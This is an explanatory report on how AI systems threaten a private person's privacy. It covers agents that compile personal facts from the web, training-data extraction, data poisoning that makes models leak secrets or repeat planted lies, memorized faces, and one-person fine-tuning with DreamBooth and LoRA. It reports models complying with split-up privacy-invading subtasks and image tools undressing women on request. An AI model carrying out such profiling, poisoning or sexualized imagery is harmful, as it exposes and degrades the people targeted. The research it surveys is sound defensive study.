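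The gap is wider when the attacker starts from a name. Chen and colleagues' agent searches the web, reads the most promising pages, and uses what it finds to choose the next search. For the same 30 scientists, the Gemini 2.5 Pro version found an average of 96 facts per person, and 93% of them were correct. It took about 21 minutes and cost less than $3 per person. The GPT-4o version found 70 facts in about five minutes, and 92% were correct. Human experts took 18 minutes to find 15 facts, all of them correct.

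| Method | Average facts per person | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without web search | 4 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro without web search | 3 | 7% |
| GPT-4o with ordinary web search | 8 | 71% |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% |
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% |

Academics are easy targets because universities and journals publish so much about them. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 30 volunteers of various ages and occupations, who checked the results themselves. The agent found about 68 correct facts per person in six minutes, and 92% of what it reported was right. The volunteers may still have been easier to find than Mira, since the researchers say about half of their main participants were scholars.

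Some of the agent's findings were inferences that no page stated. One volunteer had posted about cafés near work, weekends in another city and meals at expensive restaurants. From the places, dates and prices, the agent worked out the volunteer's weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. The volunteer confirmed all of it. An extraction attack could not have recovered these conclusions as memorized text.

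Chen and colleagues told the models to refuse tasks that invade privacy, but the agent splits its work into small steps, such as scoring a search result for relevance, and the models refused almost none of them. Wen and Li had more success with a similar instruction, which cut correct identifications on a sample of interviews from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the replies that withheld the name, the model had already found it during its search.

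An attacker, then, has little reason to try extracting a detail that is still on the web. A search for Mira's name might turn up the newsletter, with a source the attacker can check. Extraction becomes useful if all three websites delete the newsletter, because a model that trained on it earlier keeps whatever it stored. But Chen and colleagues point out that web archives and copies on other sites often preserve deleted pages. By contrast, messages from the patients at Mira's clinic were never on the web, so a chatbot fine-tuned on them might be the only place where a stranger could get them.

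## Planting data so that a model leaks or lies about a person

By adding text to the data that the clinic's chatbot trains on, an attacker can make the patients' messages easier to extract. An attacker who can get text onto pages that developers scrape can also try to make a model repeat a lie about Mira. Researchers have tested leaks with made-up personal numbers, but they have tested lies mostly on famous companies and general knowledge, so the risk of a planted lie about a private person is harder to judge.

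### Why planted text can expose an unseen record

An attacker who doesn't know a secret can still plant text that makes the real record affect the model unusually strongly. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a much simpler program than a language model. The program labels a record by a majority vote of the labels on the five most similar records in its training data.

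Suppose the attacker wants to know whether Mira's record, labelled "improved", is in the data from a medical trial. The attacker adds four copies of it, two labelled "improved" and two "not improved", plus a nearly identical record labelled "not improved". If Mira took part, the five closest records are the four copies and her real one, and the vote is 3–2 for "improved". If she did not, the nearly identical record takes the fifth place and the vote is 3–2 for "not improved". Planting only copies labelled "improved" would not work, because the program would then answer "improved" in either case.

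Language models don't take votes, but the same principle applies. Tramèr and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2 on about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia text, in which they had hidden random six-digit numbers, each after a known passage. The attacker planted the passage many times with a wrong ending. This should make the model give a very low probability to every possible number, so that the single real example has a visible effect. The attacker then had the model score all one million candidates and ranked them. The measure of success was

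exposure = log₂(number of possible values ÷ rank of the true value),

so each extra bit halves the number of guesses the attacker needs. Planting 64 passages raised the average exposure from 7.4 to 9.2 bits, which cuts the guessing to less than a third. When the attacker could also choose the text that came before the secret, for instance by designing the form that people fill in, exposure reached 11.4 bits. The median number of guesses then fell from 9,018 to 230.

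Planting helped only if the attacker knew more than about eight tokens, or roughly six English words, of the text just before the number. A stranger might guess that many words from a newsletter about a physiotherapist. But the 64 planted passages made up 0.3% of this tiny training set, a far larger share than anyone could plant in a web crawl. The attacker also needed the model's probabilities, which most chatbots do not show.

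Accurate near-copies can have the opposite effect. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) reproduced the attack's effect on membership inference, then added accurate near-copies of the targeted record. This made the attacker worse at telling whether the record was in the training data than with no poisoning. It would not help Mira much, since near-copies of the newsletter would all contain her number.

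### Teaching a model to store other people's secrets

*Teach LLMs to Phish* (Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that fine-tunes a model on private messages. An attacker plants a few dozen harmless-looking sentences containing invented personal numbers. The model seems to learn a general tendency to memorize the digits that follow such text, and when it later trains on a real person's number, it memorizes that too.

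They tested this on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights and Enron emails, to which they had added the same random 12-digit number twice. Without planted text, they never recovered the number. With 50 planted sentences that had nothing to do with the victim, they recovered all 12 digits about 10% of the time. When they knew only that the number would follow a short biography, and planted biographies of the American statesman Alexander Hamilton, they succeeded about 40% of the time.

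The attack worked better when the prompt changed the victim's name, job and city at random than when it used the exact text. Panda and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned the secret itself and not just its link to one passage. But if the model gives the same number whatever the name, the attacker cannot tell whose number it is. This problem did not arise in most of the experiments, which hid only one secret, but it would with thousands of patients in the data.

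The habit lasted surprisingly long. When the team planted the text a third of the way through pretraining and then trained on 10,000 batches of clean text, the attack still worked about 30% of the time. The secret faded faster, and the attack recovered nothing after 1,000 further clean batches. A clinic that releases its chatbot soon after training on the messages is therefore at greater risk than one that first trains it further on other text.

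Later attacks make models leak more. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) planted decoy records with the same layout as the target but random values in place of the secret. They built the decoys so that training on them makes those random values less probable. Only the real value then becomes more probable, and the model stores it as an exception. With planted data alone, the attack recovered up to 86% of the secrets, though the attacker had to know the record's layout and have a similar model to prepare the decoys on.

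Differential privacy stopped the poisoned model from writing out the secret. But an attacker who could see the penalty for any string could still find the secret by looking for a value with a much lower penalty than similar values. The noise needed in training to prevent this did serious damage to the model. The protection a clinic gets from differential privacy therefore depends on how much model quality it will give up.

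All these attackers know something about the text around the secret. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) considered an attacker who knows only the general subject. A company fine-tunes a model on conversations collected from the public, and anybody can contribute. The attacker plants conversations that teach the model to respond to a request for a question on some topic with one from its training data, hoping that it will also reveal other people's questions.

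Furukawa and Oprea mixed 50 to 200 planted examples into 5,040 genuine ones and fine-tuned four models with 7 to 14 billion weights on the mixture. They then asked the models for questions on about 400 topics, collecting an average of 100 replies per topic. The table shows the share of genuine questions that the models reproduced almost word for word in four of the eight combinations of model and data.

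| Model and training data | Nothing planted | 100 planted examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, maths | 2.4% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths and coding | 1.9% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, maths and coding | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Planting increased leakage in all eight cases, though sometimes only slightly. For the 14-billion-weight model on maths, 50 planted examples worked as well as 100. When the company instead collected chats with its own chatbot, so that the attacker controlled only the prompts, the rate for that model was 3.5%. The best filter caught only 39% of the planted examples, and most of what it flagged was genuine. A language model acting as judge caught 4%.

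The leaked items were maths and coding problems, which contain no personal data. If Mira's clinic fine-tuned a chatbot on its patients' questions, someone posing as a patient could perhaps recover other people's questions about back pain. But the attack does not target particular questions, and Furukawa and Oprea did not test whether it could link a question to a name.

### Making a model repeat a falsehood

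An attacker can plant a lie about a person without having any real record of them. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were planted. The planted text was made up of conversations in which an assistant always preferred one product to its rival, or got a fact wrong, such as whether California is larger than Texas. The team then trained the models as chatbots and compared the probabilities they gave to the planted claim and its opposite on new questions. The poisoned models still favoured the planted claims more than clean models did. The attack required no trigger phrase, so the bias would affect anyone who asked.

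That took 100 million planted tokens. Graf and colleagues tried smaller amounts, with text that favoured one company over another, such as Citroën over Renault. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the models preferred the favoured company than clean models of the same size did.

| Weights in the model | Planted share of training text | Increase before chat fine-tuning | Increase after |
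|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of the bias, and more of it in the larger model. This is more reassuring than Zhang and colleagues' result. The two teams used different fine-tuning data, which may explain the difference, and both tested models far smaller than current commercial ones.

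Planted text can also replace facts a model has already learned. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), researchers continued a model's pretraining on text that repeated false statements. Its answers changed abruptly, for instance from "puck" to "ball". Some facts changed much more readily than others under the same exposure.

In all these tests, the planted claim competed with plenty of other text about the same subject. A lie about Mira would face less competition, so it should be easier to plant, but none of the experiments used an obscure person's name.

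### What the 250-document result means for a private person

Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, used 250 documents to plant a trigger that made models produce gibberish. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or about 420,000 in all. The number of planted examples again mattered far more than their share of the data when the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and when the team poisoned fine-tuning data instead of pretraining data.

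Planting a lie about Mira might take more than 250 documents, since Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more. The model would have to repeat the lie in reply to ordinary questions in many wordings. The lie would also have to survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot, which the team did not test. They found that the language-switching trigger slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text.

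Fewer documents might be enough. Open models most readily leaked email addresses that appeared about 50 or more times in their training data, and nobody had designed those emails to be memorable. A model might likewise memorize a false claim that appears on 50 pages.

### Getting the text into the training data

Graf and colleagues got their estimate of 0.13% for web comments by multiplying three probabilities: that a page carries comments (3.4%), that a comment survives when a program extracts the page's text (71.9%), and that the page then passes the quality filters (5.5%). The filters removed planted comments only slightly more often than ordinary ones. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In a test, this removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims.

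The smallest planted share in Graf and colleagues' company test was about 520,000 tokens for the largest model, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length they used. If 0.13% of attempts succeeded, planting that many comments would take nearly eight million attempts, for a shift of about two percentage points after chat fine-tuning. The number of attempts could be higher, because the team simulated the comments and did not test them against real sites' spam protection. Graf and colleagues point out that it could be lower in a language with little text online, and Mira's language may be one of those.

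A company's fine-tuning data can be much easier to reach. If the company trains on its users' conversations, an attacker only has to become a user to add to that data.

Spreading a lie is much easier through a chatbot that searches the web, because the attacker doesn't need to influence its training. According to OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), a BBC journalist published a single blog post of invented facts, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews soon repeated them as true. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that Google's spam policies now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, though Google says this only clarifies existing rules.

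A false page about Mira would compete with few other pages in a search. The answer may link to the page, in which case she could ask the site or the search engine to remove it, and the search tool should then stop finding it. If a developer scrapes the page before it is removed, a later model may learn the claim as well.

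## Faces that image models have memorized

Mira's 20 public photographs may be in an image generator's training data, just as her phone number may be in a language model's. The generator might then reproduce one of them, including the room behind her and whoever stood next to her. It might also learn her face well enough for a stranger to generate pictures of her in scenes that nobody photographed.

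An image model can produce a recognizable likeness of a person without copying a training photograph. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023), researchers asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, and the result was plainly him but did not closely match any training picture. When given the name of Ann Graham Lotz, an American evangelist, the model produced an almost exact copy of her Wikipedia profile photograph.

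### Copies of particular photographs

To decide what counts as a copy, Nasr and colleagues compared pictures pixel by pixel, using the distance

√(Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are matching colour values in the two pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is the number of values. Identical pictures have a distance of 0. The copy of Lotz's photograph scored 0.031, while the Obama picture was more than 0.3 away from its nearest training picture. The strict limit for a copy was 0.15.

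The team expected Stable Diffusion to store mainly pictures that occurred many times among its 160 million training images. So they took the 350,000 most duplicated ones and had the model generate 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in all. Each picture starts from different random noise, so the results normally differ. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical to one another, the team treated that as a sign of a stored picture and checked them against the training data. They compared pictures tile by tile because many with plain grey backgrounds looked alike overall.

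This search found 94 copies under the strict limit and 109 when the team judged by eye. That is about one copy for every 3,200 captions, even though the team had chosen the captions most likely to work. The search succeeded most often with pictures that appeared at least 100 times, partly because it covered only duplicated pictures. Team member Eric Wallace said they could also extract non-duplicated images "in rare cases", according to The Decoder's *AI image models generate duplicates from training material*.

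Removing duplicates before training reduces memorization in image models, as it does in language models, according to the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025). But Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted training pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4, and found that systems trained on de-duplicated data still produce largely intact copies with some part changed. For example, online shops paste different posters into a picture of the same furnished room, and a program that looks for duplicates may count the results as different pictures.

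Companies can also try to block copies when a user asks for a picture. Midjourney banned the word "Afghan" from prompts to stop its model reproducing *Afghan Girl*, a famous press portrait. In *Enhancing Privacy-Utility Trade-offs to Mitigate Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that such bans do not fully prevent copying, and they build on a subtler check. At each step, Stable Diffusion estimates the noise once with the caption and once without it. The two estimates differ unusually strongly when the caption belongs to a memorized picture, so a program can detect the match at the first step and steer away from the copy. This suppresses the copy but leaves the picture in the model's weights, and anyone who runs an open model can skip the check.

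### Extraction without captions

Nasr and colleagues needed captions from the training data. Two attacks from 2026 try to find stored pictures through the model's own behaviour.

In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) start with any picture or pure noise. They add some noise, have the model remove it without a caption, and repeat this thousands of times. The picture sometimes settles on an image that the model restores again and again, and many of these images are training pictures. The attack recovered logos, product photographs and furnished rooms from Stable Diffusion v1.4, which the researchers confirmed with a reverse image search. It also worked on a small model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles.

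The researchers list no portraits among the pictures they recovered without a caption. Named people appeared only in a control test that used captions already known to trigger copies. In that test, Lotz's picture remained for another 1,000 rounds in four of five runs after the researchers removed the caption. A guessed caption for the cover of the Beatles' *Abbey Road* produced a recognizable but shifting version of the scene, which fell apart within a few rounds without the caption. The attacker must control how the model adds and removes noise, which is possible with an open model but not through an ordinary image service.

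The other attack uses a membership inference test. A diffusion model tends to estimate noise more accurately for pictures it trained on, so Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MGE*, steer each picture during generation to make it score as more likely to be training data on the test. In 250,000 attempts, they extracted 27 training pictures from Stable Diffusion v1.5, compared with 7 for the older method of generating and filtering. They apparently used captions for that model.

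The result for faces comes from a much smaller model that takes no captions and was trained only on FFHQ, a set of face photographs. In about 131,000 attempts, the attack recovered 23 of the photographs, compared with 4 for the older method. An attacker would have a real person's picture but not their name. The attack also requires access to the model's internal calculations, so again it works only on models that the attacker can run.

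### Faces a model can draw in new scenes

Most research on learned faces concerns celebrities. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many pictures of a person Stable Diffusion must train on before it can draw that person. Training many models, each on a different number of pictures of the same person, would test this directly, but the team estimated that it would cost about $10 million, so they compared different people within existing models.

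For each of 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, one study counted the training pictures that named the person in the caption and showed their face. It then generated 1,000 pictures of each person and used face recognition to score the likeness. Finally, it ordered the people by picture count and used a standard statistical method to find the count at which the likeness jumped.

| Stable Diffusion version | Pictures needed, celebrities | Pictures needed, politicians |
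|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 |
| 2.1 | 527 | 369 |

Human judges agreed with the threshold for 82.5% of the 40 celebrities they checked. The estimate assumes that the model learns equally well from every picture, which isn't quite true. Stable Diffusion drew Cacee Cobb, an American celebrity, poorly despite 706 training pictures, only six of which showed her alone. Politicians appear alone more often, which may explain their lower thresholds. The model seemed to have learned the actor Thandiwe Newton's face from 172 pictures, until the team found another 12,177 under an earlier spelling of her name. Most of the celebrities whom the model drew well despite a low count also turned out to have pictures under a second name.

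Mira's 20 photographs are far below any of these thresholds, and some probably don't have her name in the caption. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested image models on the names of 1,269 people with Wikipedia pages, from the very famous to the obscure, and on invented names with similar spelling, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. When a model has not memorized a face for a name, it invents one from clues to sex, ethnicity and age.

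A test for telling real names from invented ones performed close to chance (0.5) on the least famous tenth of the names, scoring between 0.41 and 0.56 depending on the model. For the more famous half, it scored 0.95 with SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion. Flux, a newer model family, drew celebrities much less faithfully. Users have speculated that its developer rewrote captions or removed names from them, but Alper and colleagues could not confirm this.

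Their test generates four pictures from a person's name and measures how much the faces differ, because a model that has memorized someone should produce the same face each time. It also checks whether other names produce a similar face. Mira could use such a test without giving anybody her picture, although the researchers warn against relying on it alone for a single name.

Neither study counts all the people a generator can draw. The closest thing to a count comes from CLIP, a related model that scores how well a picture matches a text. In *Multi-modal Identity Extraction*, Webster and Furon (2025) used CLIP models to match photographs of about 8,000 people, mostly well known, to a list of roughly a million names. The attack accepted a name only when it scored clearly higher than the next best one. With several hundred photographs per person, the most vulnerable model identified about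 a third of the people, and fewer than 0.5% of the names were wrong. With ten photographs per person, it identified about 19%. Another large model trained on the same data identified fewer than 1% at that level of accuracy.

One model trained on pictures with blurred faces still named about 16% of the people. Webster and Furon suggest that the blurring was too weak. Another model trained on blurred faces was much less successful when they cropped the test photographs tightly to the face, so it had also learned from whatever surrounds a face.

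These results are about naming the person in a photograph, whereas an image generator has to produce a face from a name. Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP model to encode captions, so CLIP's association between a name and a face may help it draw the person, but Webster and Furon did not test any image generators.

### Must a good model sometimes draw everyone in its data?

Kothandaraman and Pytlarz (2025) argue in *Beyond Memorization* that preventing copies cannot keep a person out of a model. Their mathematical argument concerns a model that generates pictures at random, without a name in the prompt.

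It starts from a measure of how closely the model's output matches its training data. Take any collection of possible pictures, such as all pictures of dogs. Compare the model's chance of producing a picture from that collection with the collection's share of the training data. The total variation distance, δ, is the largest gap for any collection whatever. If α is the share of training pictures that show a particular person, then

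probability that the model draws the person ≥ α − δ.

The model must draw the person with probability at least α − δ, because otherwise the pictures of that person would be a collection with a gap larger than δ, which contradicts the definition. If α is larger than δ, the chance that the person appears at least once approaches 1 as more images are sampled, just as the chance of getting a phone number does when an attacker keeps asking a chatbot.

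Suppose that a model trained on 2 billion pictures matches its data perfectly, so that δ is zero. A celebrity with 2,000 pictures makes up one in a million of them, so you would need about 690,000 samples for an even chance of seeing the celebrity, the same as for a chatbot's one-in-a-million answer. Mira has only 20 pictures, so you would need about 69 million samples for an even chance of seeing her. The table shows how these numbers change when the match is slightly worse.

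| Person | Share of the data | Distance δ | Guaranteed chance per sample | Samples for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity | 1 in 1 million | 0 | 1 in 1 million | 690,000 |
| Celebrity | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 million | 1.4 million |
| Celebrity | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million or more | none | no guarantee |
| Mira | 1 in 100 million | 0 | 1 in 100 million | 69 million |
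| Mira | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 million | none | no guarantee |

Once the distance δ reaches the person's share α, the lower bound α − δ is zero or negative, which is uninformative because no probability is below zero. Kothandaraman and Pytlarz write that the argument holds even when δ is vanishingly small, but for Mira it holds only when δ is below one in 100 million. Checking a real model to that precision would take at least hundreds of millions of pictures.

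The distance δ may also be large for a model that never copies. If the training distribution means the actual 2 billion files, none of the model's new pictures are among them, so δ is 1, its largest possible value. The bound is informative only if the training distribution means the wider population of pictures from which the files came, and then δ is very hard to know. Without a guarantee, the model may still draw Mira, even more often than her share suggests.

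In practice, people type a name, and the same inequality applies if α and δ describe only the pictures whose captions contain that name. On average, about 60% of the pictures whose captions named one of Verma and colleagues' subjects showed that subject. With a share of 0.6, the bound would still guarantee one picture in ten at a distance of 0.5. A model trained on thousands of pictures of a celebrity may well meet this far easier condition. It probably would not for Mira's name, because 20 pictures barely affect the training penalty, so the model can do well overall while getting her caption completely wrong.

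### Famous and private people

Anyone with access to a model such as SDXL can generate images of a famous person by typing in the person's name. Taking down a few photographs would hardly help someone who appears in thousands, and the model can produce scenes that no photograph shows.

The main risk to a private person from pretraining is that a model memorizes one widely copied picture of them. If an advertising agency put Mira's portrait on hundreds of clinic websites, a model might store that portrait without learning to draw her in any other scene. Without so many copies, a model asked for a picture of her would probably draw a stranger's face, though someone who has never met her could mistake it for hers.

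Random sampling is an unlikely way to find Mira. A laboratory could generate 69 million pictures, since Nasr and colleagues generated more than twice that many, but it would need a photograph of her to recognize her among them. Someone who already has her photographs can use them to train a model directly to generate her face.

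## Teaching a model one person's face from a few photographs

Someone can teach an image model Mira's face by fine-tuning it on her 20 public photographs, because nearly all of that training is about her. The same photographs are probably too few for a model to learn her face in pretraining, where they are scattered among many millions of others.

This works even if the model has never trained on a picture of Mira, because pretraining on other people has taught it what human faces have in common, such as how a nose looks from the side. Fine-tuning only has to add what distinguishes her from everyone else.

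### Tying a rare word to one subject

The best-known method, *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022), was designed for harmless uses, such as putting your own dog or backpack into new pictures. It needs only three to five photographs of the subject. Every photograph gets the same caption, which combines a rare word with an ordinary noun, as in "a [rare word] dog". Fine-tuning on these captioned photographs ties the rare word to that one dog, and the noun connects it to what the model has already learned about dogs.

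A common word such as "special" works less well because the model must first separate its existing meaning from the new one. The rare word is unrelated to the subject's name, so blocking Mira's name in prompts would not stop someone who had fine-tuned a model on her face. Testing the model with her name also would not reveal that it could draw her.

Fine-tuning reduces a penalty with two parts, averaged over many training steps:

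wₜ‖x̂(αₜx + σₜε, c) − x‖² + λwₛ‖x̂(αₛx′ + σₛε′, c′) − x′‖²

The first part is the reconstruction loss. x is one of the photographs of the dog and ε is random noise. The program mixes them in the amounts αₜ and σₜ, which depend on a randomly chosen noise level t. It gives the model this mixture and c, the encoded caption "a [rare word] dog", and the model returns x̂, its estimate of the original photograph. The double bars and the small 2 stand for the sum of the squared differences between the estimate and the photograph over all colour values. The factor wₜ sets how much each noise level counts. Many diffusion models estimate the noise instead, but a program can use the mixture to calculate either estimate from the other.

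If the reconstruction loss is used alone, the model gradually loses the ability to draw other dogs and starts to give them all the target's looks, because every fine-tuning picture captioned "dog" shows the same dog. The second part of the penalty, called the prior-preservation loss, counters this. Before fine-tuning, the unchanged model generates a set of pictures from the plain caption "a dog". In the formula, x′ is one of these pictures, c′ is the plain caption, and ε′ and s are a new noise pattern and noise level. If the model begins to draw the target from the plain caption, the first part stays low but the second part rises, which pushes the weights back. The number λ sets how strong this push is.

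To test the second part, Ruiz and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Imagen model with and without it on 15 subjects. They scored likeness with DINO, a program that compares the visual features of two pictures and gives 1 for a perfect match. Real photographs of the same subject score about 0.77 when compared with each other.

| Likeness to the subject's real photographs | Without the second part | With it |
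|---|---|---|
| Pictures of the subject | 0.712 | 0.684 |
| Pictures of other members of its class | 0.664 | 0.493 |

Without the second part, asking for any dog produced a picture that resembled the target almost as much as asking for the target itself did. The second part greatly reduced this resemblance, but it also made pictures of the target slightly less like it. In a model trained on Mira, the second part would help prevent her face from appearing on other people in a picture.

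Ruiz and colleagues tested how much the method relies on earlier training by changing the noun in the caption. Likeness was 0.744 with the correct noun, 0.454 with a wrong noun and 0.303 with no noun. When the caption called a backpack a can, the model sometimes made it cylindrical. The test used only five subjects, but the differences are large. In another example, a model given four photographs of a cat from the front could draw the cat from behind, filling in the missing parts from what it had learned about other cats. A model would invent the back of Mira's head in the same way.

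They also compared DreamBooth with Textual Inversion, which leaves the image model's weights unchanged and learns only a numerical description for a new word. On Stable Diffusion, Textual Inversion scored 0.569 for likeness and DreamBooth scored 0.668. Textual Inversion's score is still well above DreamBooth's score without a noun, so a model can express much of a new subject's appearance using only what it learned from other pictures. Leaving Mira out of the pretraining data would not protect her as long as the data showed plenty of other people.

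All 30 subjects in the main tests were objects and pets, so the scores do not measure how well the method copies a human face, where viewers notice small errors. The evidence for faces is less formal. Hawkins and colleagues looked at example pictures that people had published with models of real individuals, and many were almost indistinguishable from photographs, though the makers had presumably picked their best results.

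### Storing a face in a small file

DreamBooth adjusts all of the model's weights, so each new subject requires another full-sized copy of the model. LoRA greatly reduces the storage needed. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) developed it at Microsoft for language models, and people now use it widely for image generators.

A model's weights are arranged in large tables of numbers called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix W. LoRA leaves W alone and adds a second matrix of the same size, which it gets by multiplying two narrow ones:

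W + BA

Suppose W has 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, or 1,638,400 numbers. In the simplest case, called rank 1, B is a single column of 1,280 numbers and A is a single row of 1,280. Multiplying them works like a multiplication table, in which the entry in row 5 and column 9 is the fifth number of B times the ninth number of A. So 2,560 numbers are enough to fill all 1,638,400 cells, though only with a very regular pattern. At rank 16, the method adds 16 such tables together, which allows a more complicated pattern and takes

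16 × (1,280 + 1,280) = 40,960 numbers,

or 2.5% of the original. Training adjusts only A and B.

Hu and colleagues expected this to work because the change needed to adapt a model to one task is much simpler than the model itself. For a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, the add-on took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model.

A file that holds one person's likeness is small enough to store and send easily, and anyone who has the right open model can add it, which makes the face hard to remove. The model's developer never handles the file, so making the original model unlearn Mira would not affect the file. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that developers could filter sexual pictures out of their pretraining data, but expect only limited benefit because users can easily put such content back by fine-tuning.

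### One photograph and no training

With LoRA, the attacker still has to train something for each new person. Later methods avoid this by using an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers. The developer trains the generator once to follow these numbers much as it follows a caption. A user can then supply a photograph of somebody new, and the model can draw that person without any change to its weights.

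*DreamTuner* (2023), an intermediate step, used one reference picture and an encoder, then added a few fine-tuning steps to improve the likeness. *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a method called FastComposer that needs no fine-tuning. General image editors now do something similar when a user uploads a photograph and describes the change they want in ordinary words.

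The table compares ways to get a model to produce a particular person's face. The numbers of pictures come from studies with different standards of likeness, so they show only the rough trend.

| Route | Pictures of the person | Where the likeness is stored |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Hundreds | In the weights of the released model |
| DreamBooth | 3 to 5 | In the weights of a modified copy |
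| LoRA | About 20 | In a small separate file |
| Encoder or image editor | 1 | Nowhere, because the user supplies the photograph each time |

The image editor in the last row needs only a photograph of Mira at the moment of use, so protections that work on training data have nothing about her to filter out or unlearn. Cloaking is meant to make it harder for a model to learn a face, but here it would have to mislead the encoder. Otherwise, the attack depends on whether the attacker can get a photograph and whether the tool refuses the request.

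Whether an image editor refuses to undress someone depends on who runs it. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, tested the nine most popular image editors on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and run them in hosted apps. Seven of them undressed a woman in an AI-generated picture, used to avoid harming anyone, when given a plain request, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). The testers tried only one wording, so seven out of nine is a rough figure. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, but users of Grok, the chatbot built into X, got it to make sexualized pictures of real women in December 2025.

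The requests that other people sent to these tools are stronger evidence. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that 73% of the monitored requests were sexual. Of these, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualize a person, 95% targeted women and 6.7% targeted a minor. Only 3% of the apps showed any sign of checking their output.

Commercial "nudify" apps offer the same thing to people who wouldn't visit a site for developers. OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026) summarizes a finding by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue that YouTube and X directed more than 5.7 million users to such apps between December 2025 and March 2026. The app invents the body in the picture, but people who know the woman will recognize her face.

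### Whose faces people choose

Researchers can count personalized models, unlike uses of an image editor, because many people publish the models they make. Most of the published ones were on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 35,000 models of real people there, all tagged "Celebrity", and 80% of them were LoRA files. They also labelled 2,083 models from Civitai and Hugging Face by hand and found that 96% of the subjects were women.

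Uploads rose sharply in August 2024, when the Flux model family came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. That month, 44.3% of the Flux LoRA files the researchers examined on Civitai depicted real people.

The 100 most downloaded models were mostly of actresses and musicians, but many others were of people with much smaller audiences. More than 1,000 of the "Celebrity" models also had an Instagram tag, and 504 had a YouTube tag. Just 2,804 accounts uploaded all of the models, and one account uploaded 975. The models received only about $1,500 in tips in total, so tips were not much of a motive. Recognition may have mattered more, since Civitai ran a leaderboard for makers of celebrity models.

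Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, reached a similar total with a different method. Civitai marked models of real people with its own "person of interest" flag, which by January 2025 covered 33,804 add-ons, about 15% of those on the site. Wagner and Cetinic had three language models identify the person each add-on depicted from the file's name and tags, and kept an answer only if at least two gave the same name and country. This gave 8,243 different people, most of them associated with the United States, Britain or Japan. Actors were the largest group for both sexes, followed by adult performers among the women and public figures among the men.

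People also paid others to make pictures and models through "bounties" on Civitai, where a user posts a request and offers a reward in the site's virtual currency. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. They confirmed that 323 were for content depicting a real person, and 290 of those were for a woman.

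Only 24 of the 323 requests were openly sexual, but a model made for a harmless-looking request can later be used to make sexual pictures. Civitai was supposed to show a notice on requests for real people, telling users to keep the pictures non-sexual and offering the person a way to have the request removed. The notice appeared on only 58% of the sexual requests for real people, compared with 86% of the others.

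Some requests in this market are for private people. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reports at least one request for a person with no significant public presence online. Ghosh and colleagues describe another case, in which a user whose request had drawn criticism replied that the woman in the example pictures was his wife. Nobody on the site could check this, and she had no way to confirm whether she had agreed.

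The number of private people targeted is much harder to estimate. All three studies cover what people chose to publish, and someone who makes a model of a former partner has little reason to put it on a public site under the tag "Celebrity". Wagner and Cetinic's method would also miss most private people, because a language model can only identify someone who has a public record. The high share of women is well supported, since it holds in both the models and the requests, but the high share of famous people may partly reflect where the researchers could look. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of an anonymous forum where people request and exchange fake nude pictures, describes a spread from celebrities to ordinary people.

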